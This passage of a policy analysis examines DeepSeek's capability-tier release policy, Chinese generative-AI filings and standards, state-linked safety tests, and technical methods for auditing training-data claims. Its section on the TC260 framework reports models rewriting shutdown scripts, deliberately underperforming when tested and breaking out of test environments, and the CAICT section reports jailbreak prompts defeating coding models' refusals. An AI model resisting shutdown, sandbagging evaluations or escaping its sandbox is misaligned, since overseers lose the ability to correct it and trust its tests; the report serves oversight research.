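For a biological weapon, an assessor might start with a novice who has some laboratory equipment but cannot work out why an experiment has failed. If the model can explain the failure, the assessor would then ask whether anyone would notice the misuse. A provider can monitor a hosted service but not what someone does with a downloaded copy. Even then, mandatory screening by companies that sell DNA could stop the novice from obtaining the material. The same model may therefore cross a risk threshold in one setting and stay below it in another.

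Tse and colleagues conclude that open weights should reach a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted model, because more people can modify them and the developer has fewer ways to intervene. This supports DeepSeek's decision to approve weight releases and hosted access separately, although it is unclear from the press accounts whether DeepSeek sets a lower threshold for weights, or by how much.

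The red lines are worded broadly and leave much to interpretation. For example, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 might lower the knowledge barrier for some laboratory tasks, which is close to the language of the 2025 biological red line. One expert could reasonably conclude that help with routine laboratory work falls far short of access to a dangerous pathogen, while another could see it as the first step toward that access. Version 2.0 gives specifications for each area, but someone still has to decide whether a given set of results meets them.

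### Relative tiers and absolute limits

DeepSeek's tiers rise as other companies release better models, whereas a red line does not depend on what others release.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the strongest open-weight model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability and the best hosted model scores 80. A DeepSeek model scoring 70 is L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's unchanged model becomes L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. Similarly, if the best hosted model improves to 95, a DeepSeek model scoring 85 drops from L3 to L2.

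L1 therefore sets no absolute limit on dangerous capability. If a rival released an open-weight model that had crossed a red line, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker model of its own as L1. DeepSeek's general promise not to proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable would still apply, but it has not published what level of risk it considers unacceptable.

The two approaches can rate the same model differently. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory placed most of the models it evaluated in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Its absolute method called for extra precautions because these models were persuasive, even though many others were too. Under a rule like DeepSeek's, any of them that was weaker than the best open-weight model would have been L1 for manipulation. The laboratory's results are from July 2025 and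 are weak evidence about current models.

A good argument for DeepSeek's approach is that a weaker model adds little risk when a stronger one is already available for download, because a malicious user would choose the stronger one. Withholding the weaker model would deprive researchers and businesses of it while barely hindering an attacker. Tse and colleagues make the same point about releases that only replicate abilities already cheaply available. Nobody can withdraw the stronger model's weights, so attackers will continue to have that alternative.

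The argument does not apply to a stronger model that is available only as a hosted service. Its provider can block dangerous requests, close accounts and restrict access, so publishing the weights of a similarly capable model could give attackers capabilities they did not have. DeepSeek accounts for this by comparing candidates with open-weight and controlled-access models separately. A candidate more capable than existing open-weight models faces extra conditions even when a hosted model is much more capable.

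An open-weight model can add more than negligible risk even if it scores lower than another open-weight model. The largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which limits how many people can misuse them. A smaller model might score a few points lower but run on much cheaper hardware, which could give a dangerous ability to many people who could not use the stronger model. To account for this, DeepSeek would have to consider how easy a model is to run as well as how it scores.

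The argument is also weaker for loss of control. It assumes that an attacker chooses the most capable tool available, but a model that resists shutdown can cause harm wherever people deploy it, even if a more dangerous model exists elsewhere. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open weights amplify, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. This comparison between open and proprietary release does not show that a weaker model adds little loss-of-control risk.

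Small increases in risk can also add up. Each new leading open-weight model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and so seem acceptable compared with what is already available, but after ten releases the total increase could be large. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether this trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. DeepSeek promises to record each release's cumulative contribution, and its L2 red-line analysis could catch the problem if the red line stays fixed. The accounts don't include an amount of accumulated risk that would stop a release.

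Comparing a new model with others is a reasonable way to decide how much scrutiny it needs, but a poor substitute for a limit. DeepSeek could keep most of the benefit of its system while adding a rule that L1 candidates must also undergo a red-line analysis in any area where the strongest open-weight reference model has crossed a red line.

### Who makes the judgement

Much of the policy depends on expert judgement. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analyses for L3 models. Outsiders might therefore see only the conclusion that an L3 model's margin was sufficient, not how large it was. 程 calls quantifying the margin an unsolved problem for the whole industry. The accounts mention no required margin for L2 models, so one close to a red line could still go ahead if the committee approved it.

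The choice of reference models and tests could also put DeepSeek's model in the wrong tier. If DeepSeek puts little effort into testing its own model but compares it with a rival's best published score, its model will look weaker and may land in a lower tier. Conversely, a hosted reference model may refuse dangerous requests during testing, which makes it look less capable than it is and could push DeepSeek's model into a higher tier. Publishing the reference models, their scores and how much effort went into eliciting each model's capabilities would let outsiders check for both problems.

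The ethics committee has a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate models independent of the teams that manage releases. This could protect an evaluator who reports unfavorable results, but the final decision stays with people who work for the company, some of whom are responsible for its products. 刘 doubts whether companies will enforce their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

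The public will mainly see the model card, which DeepSeek promises with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. The documentation must identify the version, describe the training data and state the model's known limitations. It must also confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any external ones) and give the reasons for release. If DeepSeek does this on launch day, its next model will have better safety documentation than almost all the releases in the SemiAnalysis count. But the list of required contents does not include the model's tier, and without it a reader cannot tell whether the release needed the committee's approval.

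Anyone can also read the licence to check DeepSeek's promise that its licences and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms the policy identifies. DeepSeek releases weights mainly under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use the model, so it would have to add separate terms or change the licence to keep the promise. Neither would physically stop an attacker, but missing terms would be easy to spot.

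The table shows which commitments are specific enough for someone to detect a breach. "Inside only" means the commitment is specific, but evidence of a breach would normally be in DeepSeek's own records.

| Commitment | Specific enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model card with every general-purpose model | Yes | Anyone can see whether the card is missing |
| Confirm the evaluation, summarise results and give reasons for release | Yes | Anyone can check for these items, though a thin summary might pass |
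| Describe the training data | Partly | An omission is visible, but the required detail is unclear |
| Cover the identified harms in the licence and use terms | Yes | The terms are public |
| Test open-weight candidates without guardrails | Inside only | Test logs would show which system DeepSeek tested |
| Assign a tier in each risk area | Partly | Outsiders can compare models, but the tests and reference models are open to choice |
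| Apply safeguards strictly to L2 models | No | "Strictly" has no published measure |
| Consider a staged release for L2 weights | No | DeepSeek can consider it and decide against it |
| Obtain committee approval for L2 and L3 weights | Inside only | Approval records would show a breach |
| Record a safety margin before releasing L3 weights | Inside only | A missing record would be a breach, but no minimum margin is public |
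| Stop a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | No | DeepSeek decides what is acceptable |
| Maintain a committee of at least seven members | Inside only | A membership list would settle it |
| Keep evaluation and release teams independent | Partly | Shared staff would suggest a breach, but independence needs a definition |
| Monitor public reports and accept feedback after release | Partly | A missing contact channel is visible, but poor monitoring is hard to see |

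## What Chinese regulation and state-linked testing confirm

Checking much of DeepSeek's policy requires access to the company's records. Chinese regulators can ask for internal records before a service opens to the public, and state-affiliated institutes run their own tests. But both focus on unlawful or offensive content and publish little of what they find.

### How a filing works

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must file if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general-purpose chatbots. The Measures leave much of the procedure to the authorities,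 and practice can vary between provinces, but a filing usually goes like this:

1. The company assesses its service against a national standard, using its own staff or an outside testing firm, and writes a safety assessment report.
2. It applies to the CAC's provincial office. Along with the report, it normally submits its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
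3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tries out the service, usually through a test account.
4. The office passes the application to the national CAC, which reviews it again and may run more tests or ask for changes.
5. If the CAC accepts the application, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

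The public list gives the name of the model or service, the company, the province, the date and the filing number. It does not include the assessment report, the test scores or the applications that failed. An outsider can therefore confirm within minutes that a chatbot has a filing, but cannot see how well it did in testing. It is often unclear which version the filing covers. Under the national standard, companies reassess a model themselves after an important update, so a name on the list may now belong to a version that only the company has tested.

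Some releases may need no filing. The Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, such as a company that uses a model only internally or serves only foreign customers. It is less clear whether a laboratory must file if it uploads a model's weights to a download site but runs no chatbot or API. The national standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc.", and a file for download is not clearly either. If another company builds a public chatbot in China on those weights, that company has to file. Its filing would cover the chatbot, including any guardrails it added, and would be weak evidence about the weights alone. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025) warns that exemptions for open-source AI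 could pose risks without proper monitoring.

Most of the nine companies offer their main models both as a public service and as a download, so a flagship model will usually have some connection to a filing. A smaller or specialised model released only as a download may have none.

### The national standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the test a company has to pass. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction links it to filing, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting a service accepted. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft as a supporting document with more specific and practical requirements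 than the Measures.

Four of the nine companies helped draft the standard: Alibaba (through its cloud business), Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax. They should know exactly what it requires, but they also had a say in how hard it would be to pass.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information;
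- nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health;
- five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets;
- seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy, reputation, and physical and mental health;
- two apply to specialised services such as medical advice, where answers may be grossly inaccurate or simply useless.

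Assessors count a piece of training data as bad if it contains any of the first 29 risks, and they check a model's answers for all 31 risks.

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% bad | Requirement |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable | Reference method |
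| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable | Reference method |
| Answers to risky questions, by hand and by software | 1,000 questions for each method | At least 90% acceptable | Requirement; sample size is a reference method |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | Reference method |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | Reference method |

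The types of data are text, images, audio and video. The last column matters because the reference methods are in an appendix offered "for reference", whereas the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the body of the standard and have more force.

#### Working through a pass mark

For example, an assessor checking a training corpus of one billion text documents draws 4,000 at random and reads them. The sample passes if at least 96%, or 3,840, are acceptable, so it can contain up to 160 bad documents. If the sample is typical, up to 4% of the corpus, or 40 million documents, may be bad.

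The software check is stricter. It covers at least 100 million of the documents and allows 2% of them to be bad, which would mean 20 million across the corpus. The company has to pass both checks, so a corpus with 40 million bad documents would pass only if the software missed at least half of them, ignoring false alarms. This is quite possible because keyword filters can miss a false claim or a subtle insult that a human reader would notice.

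Chance also affects the result. If 4.5% of the corpus were bad, a sample of 4,000 documents would contain 180 bad ones on average, but about 7% of such samples would contain 160 or fewer and pass.

These pass marks suit common problems such as abusive language but are nearly useless for rare and dangerous material. Suppose 1,000 of the billion documents are detailed laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens. A random sample of 4,000 documents has only a 0.4% chance of including one. The software would scan about 100 of the protocols, but it would flag them only if someone had configured it to detect such material. Even if it found all 1,000, they would make up only 0.0001% of the corpus, so a company could pass and still be wrong in claiming that it had removed them.

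Companies must also keep records of where their data came from. They need licences for open-source data, collection records for data they gathered themselves, contracts for data they bought, and users' authorisation for data taken from conversations. These records would help outsiders check claims about training data, but they stay with the company and whoever assesses it.

#### Question banks and refusals

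To test a model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It should update the bank at least once a month. An assessor draws two sets of 1,000 questions, and people grade the answers to one set while software grades the answers to the other. Up to 100 bad answers in each set are acceptable.

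A model could do well on this test by refusing everything, so the standard has two further banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. In a sample of 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and no more than 15 from the second, so a general-purpose chatbot can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

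The 90% mark applies to the model's own output, before any other processing, so it is more relevant to downloadable weights than a test of the hosted service with its filters on. A filed model that passed should have some built-in resistance to producing this content, at least until someone trains it away.

However, the company writes the questions. It is also supposed to keep a bank of risky questions, use them to improve the model and then test the model again. Nothing in the standard stops it from using the same questions for training and for the final assessment. This could raise a weak model's score well above 90%. The regulator (the CAC) may catch this in its own tests, but it doesn't publish the results.

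CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, is unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The national standard has very little on models that act against their operators' wishes. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a newer government-backed document, covers this in more detail. The committee that drafted the standard released it on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Versions 1.0 and 2.0 came out in 2024 and 2025. The framework is for the whole AI industry and is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, from which DeepSeek takes its red lines.

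TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a practical problem. It cites reports of models that rewrote shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid their actions. Others reportedly broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust safety tests. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

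TC260 also says the safety mechanisms of closed models are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, because the developer alone designs them. For open models, it cites the problems of tampering and of copies that the developer can't update.

Companies are supposed to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, and to match their precautions to the level of risk, which depends on how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the framework, described testing that combines company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Li said the content of the tests should change with the technology, with assessments at each stage of the process and emergency tests when needed.

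This is still partly a goal. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said in the same report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors (hidden triggers that make software or a model misbehave) in open-source components and for the strength of guardrails. Since the national standard already covers data filtering, backdoors and harmful output, Wang's remark suggests that specialists do not regularly test how well those measures work. Discussing version 2.0's call for a national system of AI safety assessment, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the science of measuring AI safety was still immature in China and elsewhere.

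The framework is guidance, so companies do not break the law by ignoring it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. The interviewer said that version 3.0 also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models, according to the transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A company that merely says it follows the framework has made a stated claim.

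### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank behind the 2024 safety commitments, has published the most detailed state-linked evidence on a severe risk. In July 2025 it released an assessment of 15 open-source coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

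CAICT tested whether the models wrote faulty code and whether people could misuse them to write malicious code. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China gives the main results, which CAICT published in full that November. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to get around the models' restrictions, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

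These results are alarming, and CAICT deserves credit for publishing them about major Chinese companies. But ChinAI reports that CAICT anonymised most of its results, so someone choosing a particular Qwen or GLM model can't tell whether it was one of the two high-risk models. The totals still show that at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk, because only four of the 15 models did better than medium. They show much less about DeepSeek, whose two models could both be high risk or both be among the best.

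Anonymity also makes the results hard to reproduce. Anyone could download the same models, but researchers can't compare their results with CAICT's without knowing which model and version each score belongs to. Alibaba or Z.ai could solve this by publishing the CAICT results for their own models. The results also cover models from mid-2025, so they can't support a claim about GLM-5.3 or a current Qwen model.

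In another anonymous result from CAICT's November report, a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. That means the rate tripled, which could be from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant that found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning processes. A test that grades only final answers could miss such content.

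### Certificates and the ministry's benchmark

For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register models and products for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests cover five areas: the safety of models themselves (including coding models), development platforms, applications such as AI smartphones, AI used for security work, and infrastructure. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a CAICT safety certificate for a phone or a development platform. Anyone shown a certificate should ask which test it was for, which version was tested and what the score was.

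Registration is voluntary, so companies can enter only the models they expect to do well. The certified models are therefore a poor guide to the industry as a whole. A missing certificate is weak evidence of a problem, since the company may not have wanted to take part.

One of the industry ministry's research centres is also developing a standard benchmark for generative AI. It began recruiting companies and experts to help in July 2026, according to Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The centre said existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated tools will feed models many unusual inputs and jailbreak attempts, under human oversight.

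The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the national standard. The research centre helped draft that standard, so the two lists may well be the same. If so, the benchmark could make scores easier to compare but would do little to extend testing to biological weapons or loss of control. It was still under construction in July 2026, so a company cannot yet use it to support a claim about a model it released before then.

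### What a filing or certificate proves

A filing is fairly good evidence about content. It shows that the company prepared an assessment and that officials reviewed it and found the service acceptable at the time. On the scale used here, the narrow claim "the CAC accepted this service" is audited. A claim such as "our model gives safe answers 98% of the time" remains stated unless the company publishes the test, because the public list contains no scores. A high safety score also partly reflects how well a model keeps to Chinese political restrictions, since at least 400 of the minimum 2,000 test questions concern socialist core values.

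The evidence on security is weaker. Under the national standard, companies must audit their software components, look for backdoors, monitor for malicious inputs and keep training systems separate from those that serve users. But under the reference methods, assessors mostly read documents. For backdoors, an assessor confirms that the company has a method for finding them and a record of using it. The assessor doesn't have to search the model independently, or plant a backdoor to see whether the method works. A filing therefore suggests that a company has security procedures, but is much weaker evidence that they work.

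A filing proves almost nothing about severe risks. None of the 31 risks in the standard explicitly covers biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A question about making a weapon could come under terrorism, national security or other illegal content, but a company could fill its quota for all three without including one. The refusal test is little use for open-weight models, because attackers can remove the refusals. The standard also tolerates far too many errors for severe risks. A model can pass while answering 5% of the questions it should refuse, and an attacker seeking help with a pathogen can keep rephrasing a question until one version works.

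Regulators may ask more about severe risks in private, but the published rules give little sign that they do so routinely. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who helped to draft the national standard, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report promptly to the government. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT's November 2025 report rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, and did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A CAICT result for a coding model is useful evidence about cyber risk if it comes with a model name, version and score. For biological risk, neither a filing nor a CAICT certificate can replace a test designed for that risk.

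In a paper in the journal *Science*, researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba discussed the strengths of China's regulatory framework and called for a more transparent filing system, according to CoinCentral. CoinCentral describes the system as opaque even for developers. Its headline attributes the call to DeepSeek, but a paper by some of the company's researchers does not necessarily reflect company policy.

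The CAC could make filings much more useful to outsiders by publishing the exact model version it accepted, the date of the tests, who ran them, and the scores for each group of risks. It could withhold the test questions and blocked keywords, which would help people evade the filters. DeepSeek and Alibaba could publish the same details for their own models, so that outsiders would have a documented claim about content as well as a filing number.

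## Checking claims about training data

Regulators can ask a company where its training data came from, but everyone else has to start with its public statements. DeepSeek describes its data in two places. Its web page *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* covers its models in general. The supplement to its *Nature* paper on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, gives more detail on that model. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes both and lists what they leave out.

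### What DeepSeek claims

DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base, the model it later turned into R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It describes the training data for its models in general as public information from the internet and datasets licensed from other companies. It doesn't say which websites or whose e-books it used. Someone asked for the name of DeepSeek's web crawler on GitHub, where the company publishes code, and got no reply.

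The claim about licences needs different evidence. DeepSeek says it obtains proprietary data lawfully, through signed agreements, but does not name the suppliers. It is also unclear whether the e-books count as licensed or public data.

DeepSeek says it automatically filters hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement out of its training data, and uses algorithms and human reviewers to look for bias. The list does not include biological or hacking material, so it has no filtering claim to check that is relevant to severe risks.

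DeepSeek says it does not set out to collect personal information for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. It tries to screen out details such as credit card numbers but accepts that some personal information may get through. In later training, a small share of the examples may come from what users typed. DeepSeek says it encrypts and anonymises these inputs and lets users opt out.

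Lastly, DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to V3-Base and "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" during the cooldown, the final phase of pre-training. But it found many answers from OpenAI's models on web pages it had collected, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes that outputs from other companies' models could have entered the training data the same way.

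Both denials are about pre-training. R1's later training did include model-written examples, but DeepSeek names only its own models as their sources. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It did not publish the data needed to check this. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a critique that faults the study for this lack of transparency and for being hard to reproduce as a result.

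### Why open weights do not reveal the dataset

DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, but nobody can simply read the training data from them. In each training step, the model tries to predict a batch of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of data, moving them against the gradient, which is the direction in which the error on that batch grows fastest. The finished weights are the starting weights plus the sum of these adjustments. Different adjustments can add up to the same sum, so the finished weights alone may not be enough to identify the training data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that different datasets can lead to nearly the same weights.

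The weights are also far too small to hold all the training text. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 60 terabytes of text. The model's 671 billion weights take up about 0.7 terabytes. Most of the wording is lost, but outsiders can look for the parts that survive.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts each word of the text, since models usually do better on text they have trained on. Common phrases are easy to predict anyway, so testers often compare the result with another model's or concentrate on the least expected words. All of these methods require the probabilities the model gives each word, which anyone can calculate from open weights but many hosted services don't provide.

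Researchers often report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several methods on models with public training data and mostly got scores barely above 0.5. They also found that some earlier successes came from comparing older training texts with newer outside texts, so the methods may have been detecting a text's age.

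*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a much more expensive method, training many comparison models on different selections of text to see how a model behaves with and without a given document. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings, and few outsiders could afford to train even one comparison model the size of V3.

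Weak tests are especially misleading when few of the suspected texts were used in training. If a company trained on 100 of 10,000 suspected documents, a test that detects 20% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 20 documents correctly and 495 incorrectly.

Someone who owns many texts can do better by combining the evidence from all of them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared a whole collection with similar texts that the model could not have seen. In its experiments, this method identified the collections used in training with no false positives. An author could use unpublished drafts for comparison, as long as they closely resemble the published work.

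### Extracting memorised text

A tester can also try to get the model to reproduce its training data. If it continues a long, unusual passage word for word, that passage was very likely in the data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). They had no access to the weights, but they needed a huge collection of web text to confirm the matches.

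Extraction rarely gives false alarms, but it often misses text that a model was trained on. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues estimated in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025) that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, the figure was 0.13%. A publisher who can't extract a book therefore has little reason to conclude that the company didn't train on it.

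Extracting long verbatim passages from a DeepSeek model would also seriously undercut the company's more general statement that its models do not store copies of the original training data. But the model may have learned a passage from a quotation on someone else's website, so extracting it doesn't show which copy the company collected or whether it had a licence.

A tester can check a claim that training data was filtered by looking at what the model knows, as well as whether it reproduces exact wording. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats before training. Their models knew less about the subject and substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on it. If a company says it removed pathogen protocols, a tester with the weights can therefore train the model on similar material and measure how quickly the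 knowledge returns. A fast recovery suggests that the company only taught the model to hide what it knew, though a model that had learned a lot from ordinary textbooks might also recover quickly.

### Contamination tests and planted markers

Contamination can raise a model's test scores, and it also leaves evidence in the weights. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect it from the order of a test's questions. A model should not give the published order a higher probability than other orders unless it was trained on the file. A tester can compare the probability of the published order with those of, say, 999 random orders. If the model hasn't seen the file, the published order has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

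The contamination test needs the model's word probabilities, but it worked on files of 1,000 questions that appeared only a few times in the training data. It fails if the company shuffled or reworded the questions, so a negative result doesn't rule out contamination.

Website owners can prepare for a similar test by planting markers. An owner generates many random strings, publishes one and keeps the rest secret. If a later model assigns the published string a much higher probability than the secret ones, its developer almost certainly trained it on a copy. Because the published string was chosen at random, the owner can calculate the false-alarm rate, which is rarely possible with ordinary membership inference.

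A marker planted in text to reveal whether a model trained on it usually has to appear many times in the training data to be detectable. Wei, Wang and Jia, in *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024), could reliably detect strings in a 176-billion-parameter model if they appeared at least 90 times in its training data. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times in the training data of a much smaller model. Longer sentences repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. Developers often delete repeated text before training, which would remove many markers. The method also doesn't work on models that finished training before anyone planted markers.

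### Signs of copying from another model

Models have recognisable writing habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) describes a classifier that identified which of five chatbots had written a text with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The method needs only samples of each model's output.

However, that figure measures how well the classifier identifies an author, and is weak evidence of whether one model trained on another's text. In 2025, the developer Sam Paech said that an updated R1's phrasing had become more like that of Google's Gemini, and suggested that Gemini had replaced OpenAI's models as a source of its synthetic data. iAfrica reported this and added that V3 had sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Both observations are reasons to investigate, but ChatGPT's answers are common on the web and DeepSeek says it collected some by accident,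 so a resemblance can't show whether copying was deliberate.

A provider can get much stronger evidence by watermarking its model's answers, slightly biasing the choice of words according to a secret pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on such answers picks up traces of the pattern. They could detect these traces with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Open weights make the test easier, but it can't show whether a company deliberately copied the provider's model or trained on watermarked answers it found on the web.

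### Sampling the corpus under confidentiality

An auditor can inspect the data directly if the company consents. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and works on the company's machines, but chooses the sample, so the company cannot offer only its cleanest files. The auditor can also ask for each document's contract or collection record, which is the only direct way to check most licensing claims.

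Random samples, such as the 4,000-item checks in China's national standard, can easily miss rare material. If a sample of *n* documents contains no bad ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of bad documents in the whole corpus is below about 3/*n*. For a clean sample of 4,000, that limit is 0.075%, which still allows up to 750,000 bad documents in a corpus of a billion. To check that a company removed pathogen protocols, an auditor would have to search the whole corpus, preferably with search terms the company did not see in advance.

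A company could show an auditor a cleaned-up copy of its training corpus. To guard against this, the company could publish a hash of the corpus before training. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, so the auditor could confirm that the corpus hadn't changed since then. The hash would not prove that the company trained the model on that corpus.

### Proof of training data

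Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tackled this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They proposed "proof of training data", in which a company keeps a detailed record of the training run and a verifier checks it against the weights. In outline:

1. Before training, the company commits to a random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. This stops it from choosing convenient starting weights afterwards.
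2. During training, it saves regular checkpoints (copies of the weights), along with the settings and the exact data used between them.
3. The verifier checks that the last checkpoint matches the released model.
4. The verifier picks some segments, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and checks that the result is close to the saved weights. It may not match exactly, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently.
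5. For other segments, the verifier uses a cheaper test. Models predict text unusually well just after training on it, so the data listed for a segment should show a temporary improvement at the next checkpoint. If it doesn't, the company probably used something else.

The cost of step 4 depends on how much training the verifier repeats. SiliconANGLE (2025) puts the GPU time for R1 at $5.6 million. For a run of that cost, repeating 10 of 1,000 equal segments would cost about $56,000. If the company had falsified 100 segments, the verifier would have about a 65% chance of picking at least one. If it had hidden a small, dangerous dataset in a single segment, the chance would be 1%. The cheaper test can cover more segments, but it checks for listed data that the company did not use, so it may miss a small unlisted addition.

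Storage is expensive too. A thousand checkpoints of a model the size of V3 would take up about 1.3 petabytes at two bytes per weight, and repeating the training accurately requires saving other data. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the company's secrets.

The method caught every attack that the authors knew of from research on proof of learning, an earlier scheme for showing that a company carried out a training run. However, one of their main test models was GPT-2, which is over 5,000 times smaller than V3. The method also can't show where a document came from, so the record might prove that a company trained on a particular answer but wouldn't show whether a person or Claude wrote it.

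### The 2026 distillation dispute

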